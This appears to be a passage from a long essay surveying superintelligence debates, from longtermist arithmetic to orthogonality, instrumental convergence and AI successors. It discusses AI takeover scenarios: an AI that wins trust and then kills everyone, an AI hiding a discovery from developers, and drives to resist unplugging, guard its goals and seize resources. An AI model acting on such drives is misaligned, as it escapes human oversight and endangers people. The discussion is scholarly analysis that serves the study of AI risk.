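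On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

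This is the best evidence so far that superior intelligence can produce a strategic resource by thought alone. Encryption protects banks, governments and armies, and the world's best mathematicians have tried for decades to find weaknesses in it. But a discoverer may not have a monopoly, since two companies made their discoveries separately at about the same time. If only one had found a weakness and told nobody, it could have gained far more from it, as could an AI that hid a discovery from its developers.

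### Pinker against Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that risk advocates misunderstand intelligence. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

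Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case needs only the everyday sense of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. Animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the models that translate best are also among the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. He also reminds Pinker of earlier doubts about AI progress and points out that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

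Alexander is more convincing about progress, but his evidence doesn't show that every ability improves at the same rate, and the skills that win power may be among the slow ones. Models have improved most on tasks that a computer can check, while diplomacy and generalship have no set of correct answers to check against. Pinker is also right that thought can't replace observation, which MIRI concedes in its remarks about testing. But this limits people as well as AIs, and an AI doesn't have to know everything to defeat opponents who know less.

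Pinker also objects that people project a human "will to power" onto software. One reader of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* remembers this as his main theme in an earlier discussion. Risk advocates answer that power is useful for almost any goal. The objection hardly matters to the dominance doctrine, because a general or a chief executive can supply the ambition, and the AI need only be obedient and very capable.

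### Access to the world

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people became powerful through tools and institutions, since human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, and that AI is another such tool. A highly intelligent system can therefore be harmless if its owners limit what it can access. They recommend familiar computer security methods, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

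They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had already complained that charity experiments don't test this, because many people give to charity willingly. The persuasion results of 2026 do not refute their prediction.

MIRI replies that companies build AI so that it will have a large effect on the world, and therefore give it the access it needs. An AI sealed in a bunker would be safe but useless. Competition makes this worse, because a company or an army that checks every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker (2026) cites as implausible in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the AI gets most of its power from people who trust it and are pleased with its work. It first cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people believe that alignment is solved.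 It spreads factories and solar panels across empty land, and kills everyone only in 2030, when it no longer needs them.

Power in the AI industry today also depends on more than intelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it paid for much of OpenAI's work and supplied its computers. It offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and Altman soon returned to OpenAI. O'Sullivan suspects that talk of superintelligence mainly helps such companies attract money and avoid regulation. That may be true, but the forecast could still be right. A company that could switch off OpenAI's computers in 2023 had power over it, and a future AI would have to overcome or win over whoever controls its electricity and chips. Their power to refuse will shrink if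 hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on the AI, because switching it off would then hurt them too.

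## Is the cosmic future decided in this century?

Astronomers have found no other civilisation, so a superintelligence that could overpower everyone on Earth would have no known rivals elsewhere. Whoever held power here when space travel became easy could decide what happens to a great many stars. The strong form of the fourth superintelligence premise is that people alive now will settle this for good by how they develop AI. Believers need to show that the future could be enormous, that the decision will come soon, and that nobody could reverse it later.

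### Energy and lives

Accelerationists tend to measure the future in energy. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his scale in 1964 to help the search for alien civilisations. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later gave it a formula that also covers the values between the types:

K = (log10 P − 6)/10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, so K is (13.3 − 6)/10, or about 0.73. Type I begins at 10^16 watts and Type II at 10^26, and a civilisation that used the Sun's whole output would rate about 2.06. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small rise in K requires a large increase in power. Rising from 0.73 to 1 requires 500 times as much power, and each whole step after that requires a further ten-billion-fold increase.

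Kardashev devised his scale to classify civilisations, but e/acc made climbing it a goal. According to Truthdig, Guillaume Verdon describes accelerating effectively as "climbing the Kardashev gradient". The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* justify leaving the solar system on the grounds that most free energy lies outside it.

Longtermists count the potential lives at stake. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many are lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom assumes that the supercluster contains 10^13 stars, that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second. Each star could then support 10^25 simulated people at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^38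 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second. If the people are all biological and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom says the exact figures don't matter, only that they are huge. His moral assumptions that these lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts for much the same whenever it is lived matter more. Someone who thinks we have duties only to people who will exist anyway can accept all of his astronomy and still deny that anyone has lost anything.

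A civilisation with efficient computers could also support more minds than one that used more energy and so rated higher on Kardashev's scale. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that the American economy grew by about half in 20 years without using more energy. He would therefore not treat energy use as a reliable measure of progress.

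### Why the date depends on AI

The time needed to climb the scale depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The table assumes steady growth from 20 trillion watts.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to Type I | Years to Type II |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 620 | about 2,940 |
| 2% | about 310 | about 1,480 |
| 20% | about 34 | about 160 |
| 100% | about 9 | about 42 |

If energy use grows 2% a year, humanity will reach only about 0.79 on the Kardashev scale by 2100, so ordinary growth gives no reason to single out this century. Growth would have to become several times faster for humanity to reach even Type I within the lifetime of people now alive, and those who expect this usually cite an intelligence explosion.

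Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes this argument in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. He accepts the common explanation that economic growth stopped accelerating because families became smaller, and thinks that AI able to automate science and technology would make it accelerate again. He thought such AI would more likely than not be developed this century, and expected the long-run future to arrive soon afterward.

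But space is too large for all of that future to arrive quickly. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so no growth rate could produce a Type III civilisation, which uses the energy of a whole galaxy, within tens of thousands of years. So the claim must be that this century sets a course that later ones can't change. At his boldest, Karnofsky argues in *The Most Important Century* that the main force in world events will create "highly stable civilizations" that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

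One possible source of this stability is the "digital people" Karnofsky imagines, conscious minds that run on computers. A tyrant who controlled those computers could copy or reset the people in them, and might stay in power far longer than one whose subjects and police grow old and die. Another possible source is Bostrom's singleton, which would have no rival able to remove it.

Extinction would be permanent even without any of these mechanisms. An existential catastrophe is one that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of one by 2100 at one in six, and according to MacAskill, misaligned AI accounted for almost two-thirds of that risk. It is easier to see how this century could ruin the future than how it could guarantee a good one, because survivors could still go wrong in later centuries.

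The strong premise fits e/acc less well than it fits longtermism. Verdon expects many intelligences to keep competing, and that competition would go on changing whatever values people built into the first ones. If physics favours expansion, a mistake this century should only delay it.

### A million satellites

In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired his AI company, xAI. SpaceX's statement, quoted by IT-Online, proposed a million satellites to serve as data centres and called them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Musk described the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026).

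Verdon has used almost the same phrase about the light of consciousness. Musk has also called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", so he is comfortable with the language of both groups.

The plan itself would move humanity very little up the Kardashev scale. According to Telecompetitor, Musk expects each ton of satellite to provide 100 kilowatts of computing, so launching a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts annually. That is half a percent of humanity's present power use, and would raise K by about 0.0002. He hopes eventually to launch a terawatt a year. At that rate, if no satellite ever failed, reaching Type I would take about 10,000 years and Type II about 100 trillion years, thousands of times the age of the universe.

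Reaching Type II in any reasonable time would require factories in space that build more factories. Musk mentions "self-growing bases on the Moon", but nobody has built anything like one. The plan also has a nearer commercial reason, since AI companies are short of electricity, sunlight in orbit is nearly constant, and SpaceX sells launches. Musk predicted that within two or three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI. That forecast could prove right or wrong without being evidence for or against reaching Type II.

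### Do we live at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", though he meant the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) points out that a person can care most about the far future without thinking that the present is pivotal. He had the impression that many longtermists he knew put the chance that we live at the most influential time ever above 30%, but he thought it was far lower.

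MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second probability to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times as likely if the person were among that million as if they were not. For a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, the equivalent ratio is about three.

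He compares the claim to a pack of cards dealt in perfect order, which should make you suspect that nobody shuffled it. In the same way, people who conclude that history turns on their own lifetimes have probably made a mistake somewhere. He quotes Li Si, who more than 2,000 years ago urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". (Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si had noticed something real, but there have been other important moments since.)

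However, we are not a random sample of everyone who will ever live. We live on a single planet, before any expansion into space. Karnofsky observes that even if expansion began 100,000 years from now, we would still be among the earliest people in a galaxy-wide history. Economic growth is also unusually fast. MacAskill calculates that if the economy grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace can't last.

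He considers this the best argument against his own view. He says that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, we should assign at least a 10% chance that it falls within a 10,000-year period that includes us. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives ours a 0.1% chance, which is small but far higher than one in a hundred million. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100, which some statisticians call decisive, would raise it to about 9%. Once we account for our unusual position, the result depends much more on the quality of the evidence about AI than on the number of people still to come.

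MacAskill also argues that people become more influential as they learn more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival. Such a person would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it trying to improve the far future, and we may be in the same position relative to our descendants. Money invested at 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. But the case for saving assumes that our descendants will still be able to shape the far future, which people who expect AI to determine it first deny.

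Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous. The definition also allows someone to live at a pivotal time without being influential. MacAskill gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who could have changed humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it. This century could likewise decide the future even if most of us have no idea how to improve it. MacAskill's case is therefore stronger as a warning against overconfident philanthropy than as a refutation of the premise.

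He has since largely changed his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had noticed that people who reasoned from specific details had predicted the pandemic, solar power and AI better than people who relied on long-run averages. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He admitted that he had compared their records only informally, and that the forecasters with the best records did not share his views.

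MacAskill had good reason to change his view of how soon powerful AI will arrive, and progress since then supports the change. But his new evidence is mostly about speed, and fast progress would not necessarily settle the long-term future. Even if an AI automated all of science by 2030, people or other AIs could still be free to change course in 2130.

### How long would the future last?

David Thorstad, another philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better, but disputes Bostrom's arithmetic. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for the next billion years, for a total of 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^−8, or a hundred million lives.

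In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) replies that this tiny reduction is larger than it looks. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million in every century. We may be able to reduce the risk in our own century, but we have little control over the ten million that follow.

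Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, also argues that people who think the risk is high should expect less from reducing it. Suppose that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × r to the chance of surviving it. The expected value of surviving it, including everything that follows, is v/r. The benefit is therefore

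(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The r cancels out. If the risk is higher, we have more of it to remove, but the future we save is likely to be shorter. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

A constant risk is also bad news for anyone who hopes to settle the galaxy.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Chance of surviving 100,000 years |
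|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | about 1 in 10^97 |
| 1% | 99 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 37% |

Thorstad adds that human populations don't automatically grow to fill the available space. If fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. This is a good objection to estimates that assume a crowded Earth for millions of years. It matters little for estimates that include AIs or digital people, whom Thorstad sets aside, because factories could build computers to run them regardless of how many children people have.

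The usual answer to the argument about risk is that we live in what Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls to almost nothing. Thorstad agrees that the large numbers would hold if this were true, but thinks it unlikely. Moving to other planets may not make humanity that safe. MacAskill thinks a hostile superintelligence would find it only slightly harder to kill everyone in two planetary systems than in one. People who accept the superintelligence premises have a better reason to expect the risk to fall, since a friendly superintelligence might guard against every other danger for as long as it lasted.

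Even a small chance of such safety makes the stakes very large again. Thorstad discusses an estimate that 10^36 people could live in the Milky Way. A one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching that future safely is still worth 10^33 lives in expectation. This calculation multiplies a small, uncertain probability by an enormous number, and MacAskill concedes that philosophers have no good theory of how to do that.

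### The people now alive

Émile Torres's objection would stand even if all the numbers were right. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, a 2023 interview in Current Affairs, Torres warns that people can use the promise of "astronomical future value" to excuse wrongdoing. If reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, a government that reasoned from that figure alone could accept tens of millions of deaths to achieve it. An accelerationist could similarly misuse Bostrom's other figure, 10^29 lives a second, to dismiss the loss of people's jobs or homes as trivial.

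*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* answers that there are limits to what longtermism can justify, and that neither settling space nor maximising total happiness is essential to it. MacAskill says that we must not violate people's rights even if doing so would do more good overall. Bostrom himself concluded that humanity should put safety far ahead of speed. These replies clear longtermism of endorsing atrocities, but they are less reassuring about powerful people who accept the numbers and ignore the limits.

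Torres also asks who agreed to this future. On October 5, 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning humanity. Nine days later, Torres wrote in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, roughly 8.3 billion don't want AI to take over. The figure is rhetorical, but very few people have ever had a say in whether their civilisation should climb the Kardashev scale.

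Risk advocates can make their case without appealing to the cosmic future. The 2023 statement on extinction doesn't mention future generations, and Yudkowsky and Soares's central warning is that everyone on Earth will die. A 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, more than die in a year from all causes. At Hinton's 10% chance, expected deaths would be 830 million.

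Bostrom considered this way of reasoning in 2003. He thought that if only people already alive count, and none of them will live to benefit from the resources of space, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else. The fourth premise therefore matters more to a risk advocate whose p(doom) is low. At 10% or 90%, the danger to people now alive is reason enough for drastic action, but at one in a million, the expected deaths among them number about 8,300, and only the trillions of people not yet born could make preventing extinction humanity's first priority.

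## Does greater intelligence bring its own goals?

People who accept all four superintelligence premises can still disagree about what a superintelligence would do. Risk advocates generally think it could have almost any goal, and that most of those goals would be bad for us. Nick Land thinks intelligence has a goal of its own, which is more intelligence, and that attempts to tie a superintelligence to human values will fail. Others hope that a machine much wiser than us would work out what is right and do it, without anyone having to give it human values first.

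### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the risk advocates' view the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard form. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it wants as a means. "Orthogonal" refers to the right angle between the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other final goals, there could be an agent at almost every point.

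Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Another could have the sole goal of calculating digits of pi. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values, which are far more complicated. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

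The thesis goes back to David Hume's *Of the will and direct passions*, a part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that calls reason "the slave of the passions". Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A person who believes that the shop shuts at six will hurry only if they want something from it. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about human suffering and have no wish to prevent it.

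Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become superintelligent without forming them. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer idea of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be highly intelligent in how he plans around it.

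The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, not which ones companies are likely to build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated in practice. The criticism is fair, because the paperclip example refutes the view that intelligence guarantees good goals, but a risk advocate still has to argue separately that developers are likely to produce AI with bad ones.

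### Why a harmless goal might not be safe

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous. In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It could play better with more computers, so it has a reason to break into other people's. It also has a reason to keep anyone from changing its goal, because a future version whose goal was to win at draughts would win fewer chess games. The robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody programmed these further aims into it.

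Omohundro calls such aims drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims in life file tax returns, for example, but few feel an urge to do so. He prefers the term instrumental convergence, for the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. He lists self-preservation, protection of one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

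Even an AI with a modest final goal might keep using resources after achieving it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9% sure that they all meet the standard. Another inspection could make it 99.99% sure. The gain is tiny, but the AI has no other goal, so it has no reason to save the steel and electricity that the inspection uses, or to stop after that one.

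The danger comes from combining the two claims. If orthogonality is true, we can't assume that a superintelligence will be benevolent. If instrumental convergence is also true, we can't assume that one with a trivial goal will leave us alone, because it could use the materials and energy we depend on and might regard us as a threat. It might cooperate for years while it needed people to run its computers. Bostrom warns that an AI whose goal is to calculate pi would act against us as soon as it expected to get more digits that way.

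Instrumental convergence is a tendency with exceptions, and Bostrom lists several. An agent with rivals as strong as itself may lose more than it gains by seizing resources, and one with access to good advice may not need to become more intelligent. An agent might even change its own final goals. Omohundro mentions an agent that gives itself a real desire for revenge and reveals that desire to its enemies so that they believe its threats.

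### Land's attack

Land accepts Omohundro's list of drives but denies that they are only means to other goals. In his blog post *Against Orthogonality*, quoted at length in Malcolm Pollack's 2017 post *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he argues that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He reasons that every final goal in nature began as an instrumental one and then grew out of proportion. Curiosity, for instance, presumably helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, and some people now devote their lives to pure mathematics.

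Land then argues that minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake will outcompete the rest. Using intelligence to become more intelligent makes a mind better at everything, including further self-improvement. A mind that serves some outside goal, whether paperclips or human welfare, has to spend part of its effort on that goal and will fall behind. Land similarly expects capital to escape the human purposes it once served.

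Land makes a more personal argument in his essay *Will-to-Think*. Risk advocates often explain goal protection with a story about Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi enormously more intelligent but might also transform his values in ways he couldn't understand without taking it. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. Anyone who refuses the pill must answer yes, and Land thinks that answer contradicts itself, since only thinking could justify it. He calls the desire to take the pill the will-to-think.

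### Where a value comes from

The claim about nature may well be true of evolution, as Pollack grants, but it doesn't follow that only the drives are real purposes. Parental love probably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but people who adopt a child love the child whether or not it helps their genes. Once a means has become a final goal, people pursue it even where it no longer serves its old purpose. Land's own premise therefore gives some support to orthogonality. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet it produced minds that invented contraception and care about music, justice and dead strangers.

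Risk advocates cite the same history as a warning that training an AI for one goal may give it another. Land takes it to mean that no one can hold a powerful mind to a goal from outside. Both readings imply that control is difficult, but not that all minds that escape control want the same thing.

*Artificial Will*, an essay published by Urbanomic, reaches Land's conclusion through Nietzsche's idea of the will to power. Nobody can pursue any end without means such as skill, creativity and resources, so it concludes that acquiring means is the true end of intelligence. But needing a means doesn't make it the end. People need transport to go on holiday, for example, but the transport is rarely why they go.

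### Would a mind with an outside goal lose?

A superintelligence that wanted paperclips would understand Land's argument about competition as well as he does. It could put all its effort into becoming more intelligent while rivals remained, and make paperclips later. Until then, it would behave like a mind that valued intelligence for its own sake.

Even an impatient paperclip maker might not lose much. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles in size every month. The other uses a little of its resources to make paperclips and grows 1% more slowly. After 100 months, the first would be only twice as large as the second. If each had started at one kilogram, both would by then outweigh the Earth, so they would run out of material long before the slower one fell far behind. A handicap this small would eliminate the slower AI only in a long struggle over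 a fixed supply.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) offers the most careful recent version of Land's case. It concedes that a highly intelligent paperclip maker could exist and that superintelligence needn't be kind. But it argues that such a goal would be unlikely to survive competition and self-improvement, partly because the AI would have to keep working out what "paperclip" means as its understanding of physics changed. It admits that a singleton is a strong objection, since an AI that had already beaten all its rivals could keep a foolish goal. It replies that even a singleton must repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants, so it would always need intelligence. That is probably true, but an AI could always need intelligence to pursue its goal without intelligence becoming the goal.

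Competition does not always reward intelligence either. A reader of the essay points out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few clever ones. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which swims about when young until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

Land's argument is strongest if many AIs compete for a very long time and no one can enforce a truce. Copying errors and small competitive disadvantages might then gradually eliminate any goal that didn't help an AI win, including kindness to humans. If one AI wins early, the goals it has at that moment could last. The dispute over goals therefore depends partly on the earlier one between Guillaume Verdon and roon over whether there will be a single winner. Land gives people no reason to feel safer in either case, because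 a mind that wanted only intelligence would need the same energy and materials as one that wanted paperclips.

None of this establishes what ought to win. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani accuses positions like Land's of making themselves immune to reasons. He also disagrees with Bostrom. According to *Artificial Will*, he thinks a true intelligence must be free to keep revising its own goals without end, which rules out both a permanent paperclip maker and a mind permanently governed by its drives.

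### Should Gandhi take the pill?

Land presents the pill as a choice between trusting thought and refusing to think, but Gandhi could decline it, as he might decline an untested brain operation, and still value thinking. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or increase his intelligence a little at a time and check the results. He could also study ethics first, to get a better idea of which changes to his values would be improvements.

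Much of Land's argument also depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at reaching goals. In that sense, a more intelligent Gandhi with different goals would be a worse guide to what the present Gandhi cares about. Land could answer that intelligence includes the ability to judge goals. He would then need to show that the pill improves this ability, but in the story it is only known to change Gandhi's goals.

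Land is right, however, that learning can change a person's values, as the pill would, though less strongly. Reading philosophy turns some people into vegetarians, and Bostrom notes that people choose to have children although they expect parenthood to change what they value. A person who refused every experience that might alter their values would have to stop thinking about anything important. Land finally falls back on asking who will win, the people who take the pill or the people who don't. That returns to the subject of competition, and winning wouldn't prove that the people who took the pill had been right to take it.

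### Obliqueness

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that greater intelligence changes an agent's values without making all agents agree. She uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between weak orthogonality, which holds only that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist, and strong orthogonality, which holds that pairing intelligence with a particular goal creates no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve that goal. Taylor rejects the strong form. She also rejects "diagonality", her version of Land's view, in which final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

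One argument that intelligence affects goals is based on consistency. Omohundro describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could drive in circles forever. A more intelligent agent would notice the waste and make its preferences consistent, so intelligence does affect what it wants. But consistency doesn't lead agents to the same goals, since a perfectly consistent agent could value either paperclips or poetry.

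Another argument is that an agent's goals may become unclear as the concepts it uses to understand the world change. An AI might begin with an everyday idea of a paperclip and later come to understand the world as quantum fields. It would then have to decide whether a molecule-sized or simulated clip counts as a paperclip. Its original goal may not answer that question, and its new knowledge of physics doesn't either. The same problem could arise for human values such as freedom.

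Taylor also argues that it can be impossible to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values by observing only its behaviour. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 20% and rates getting wet as a loss of 10, while another thinks the chance is 40% and rates getting wet as a loss of 5. Both expect a loss of 2 from leaving the umbrella at home, so they make the same choice. Taylor concludes that if intelligence changes beliefs, we shouldn't expect values to stay the same. This is less persuasive than her other arguments, as she partly admits, because a chess program can store its goal separately from its knowledge of openings even if an observer can't tell the two apart.

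Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are about three degrees from perfectly aligned, which is close to Land's position, though she isn't sure what the number measures. The researcher Wei Dai replied that in practice her view is much nearer to Yudkowsky's. If mature superintelligences could have different values, and we would welcome only some of them, it matters which kind people build. Taylor compares the situation to steering a boat in a current. Her thesis makes alignment more complicated, since the crew must account for the current, but it gives them no reason to stop steering.

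### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

Some people hold a much more comforting view than Land's, that intelligence leads to moral goodness. Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to counter the instinct that a sufficiently clever AI would "figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He wanted people who believe this to argue for it instead of treating it as the default.

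The argument assumes moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. It also assumes that a superintelligence would discover these truths, which is plausible if they exist and reasoning can reach them. But a mind could know that cruelty is wrong and not care, so the argument also needs motivational internalism. The philosopher Danielle Bromwich (2013) defines this as the claim that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must be motivated to do it.

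Externalists deny this, pointing to psychopaths and to people with depression, who may know what they ought to do but feel no motivation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes a harder case, the "amoralist", who seems rational and strong-willed and makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. According to Finlay's *Metaethics* (2012), externalists hold that moral judgements move only people who have a relevant desire, while some other philosophers reject Hume's view and think beliefs can motivate by themselves.

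Even if sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, as internalism holds, an AI might not act morally. A person can feel some motivation to keep a promise and break it anyway, so the AI's moral motive would have to outweigh its other goals. The AI might also never make sincere moral judgements. It could predict perfectly what people call wrong and how they will react without judging anything wrong itself, and those predictions would be enough to run a company or win a war. Bostrom likewise says that even moral facts with the power to motivate need not refute the orthogonality thesis.

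*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a narrower argument. It accepts that Hume's gap between facts and values protects an AI's final goal from moral criticism, but argues that the gap matters less for how the AI pursues that goal. Honesty and cooperation are useful to almost anyone who has to deal with equals, but their usefulness gives an AI no reason to keep treating its partners well once it no longer needs them.

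A more recent hope comes from observing language models. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that the safety researcher known as Davidad has become much less worried about AI because models seem to be grasping a "natural abstraction of the Good". Davidad expects models that improve themselves from here to become morally better too. This claim covers only superintelligences that start close enough to goodness, so it is compatible with the possibility of one that cares only about making paperclips.

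### What trained models can show

These views lead to different expectations about what will happen to models' goals as developers make them more intelligent.

| View | Expected change in goals |
|---|---|
| Orthogonality | None in particular; goals depend on how developers train the model |
| Land | Drift towards intelligence and resources as ends in themselves |
| Obliqueness | Real changes, but different ones for models that start differently |
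| Moral convergence | Agreement on the same moral principles, even after very different training |

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* names results that researchers could look for and that would count against Land's side. One would be that increasingly capable models keep exactly to their training goals while their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another would be that systems able to modify themselves protect the goals they inherited.

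A single very capable model with a bizarre final goal would show that high intelligence can coexist with such a goal, which few people dispute. A trend towards kindness in more capable models would be harder to interpret. Companies keep the models that customers and safety teams like, so the trend might reflect that choice, or more alignment training, instead of greater intelligence. Models also learn from human writing. If several of them share a sense of decency, they may all have got it from that writing, whereas even a mind that had never read any should be able to discover a moral truth.

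Instrumental convergence also makes a model's goals harder to test. A model may behave well because it values good behaviour or because good behaviour helps it get something else, and in most ordinary situations both kinds of model would act alike. Land's prediction about the long run remains untested because no model has yet rewritten itself over many generations in open competition with others.

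## Would AI successors that replaced humanity carry value?

An AI successor is an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, that takes over from humanity as the main shaper of the future. People who argue about a superintelligence's goals usually assume that such a takeover would be a disaster, but some researchers and investors would welcome an impressive enough successor even if humans died out. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea, held in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

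The debate often runs four questions together:

1. Would the successors be conscious, so that they had experiences at all?
2. Would they value anything good?
3. Must they descend from us, and must we have agreed to them?
4. May they replace people who are alive now?

The answers can differ. A conscious AI might pursue a pointless goal, and a wise and happy one might have killed eight billion people to replace humanity.

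### The people who welcome successors

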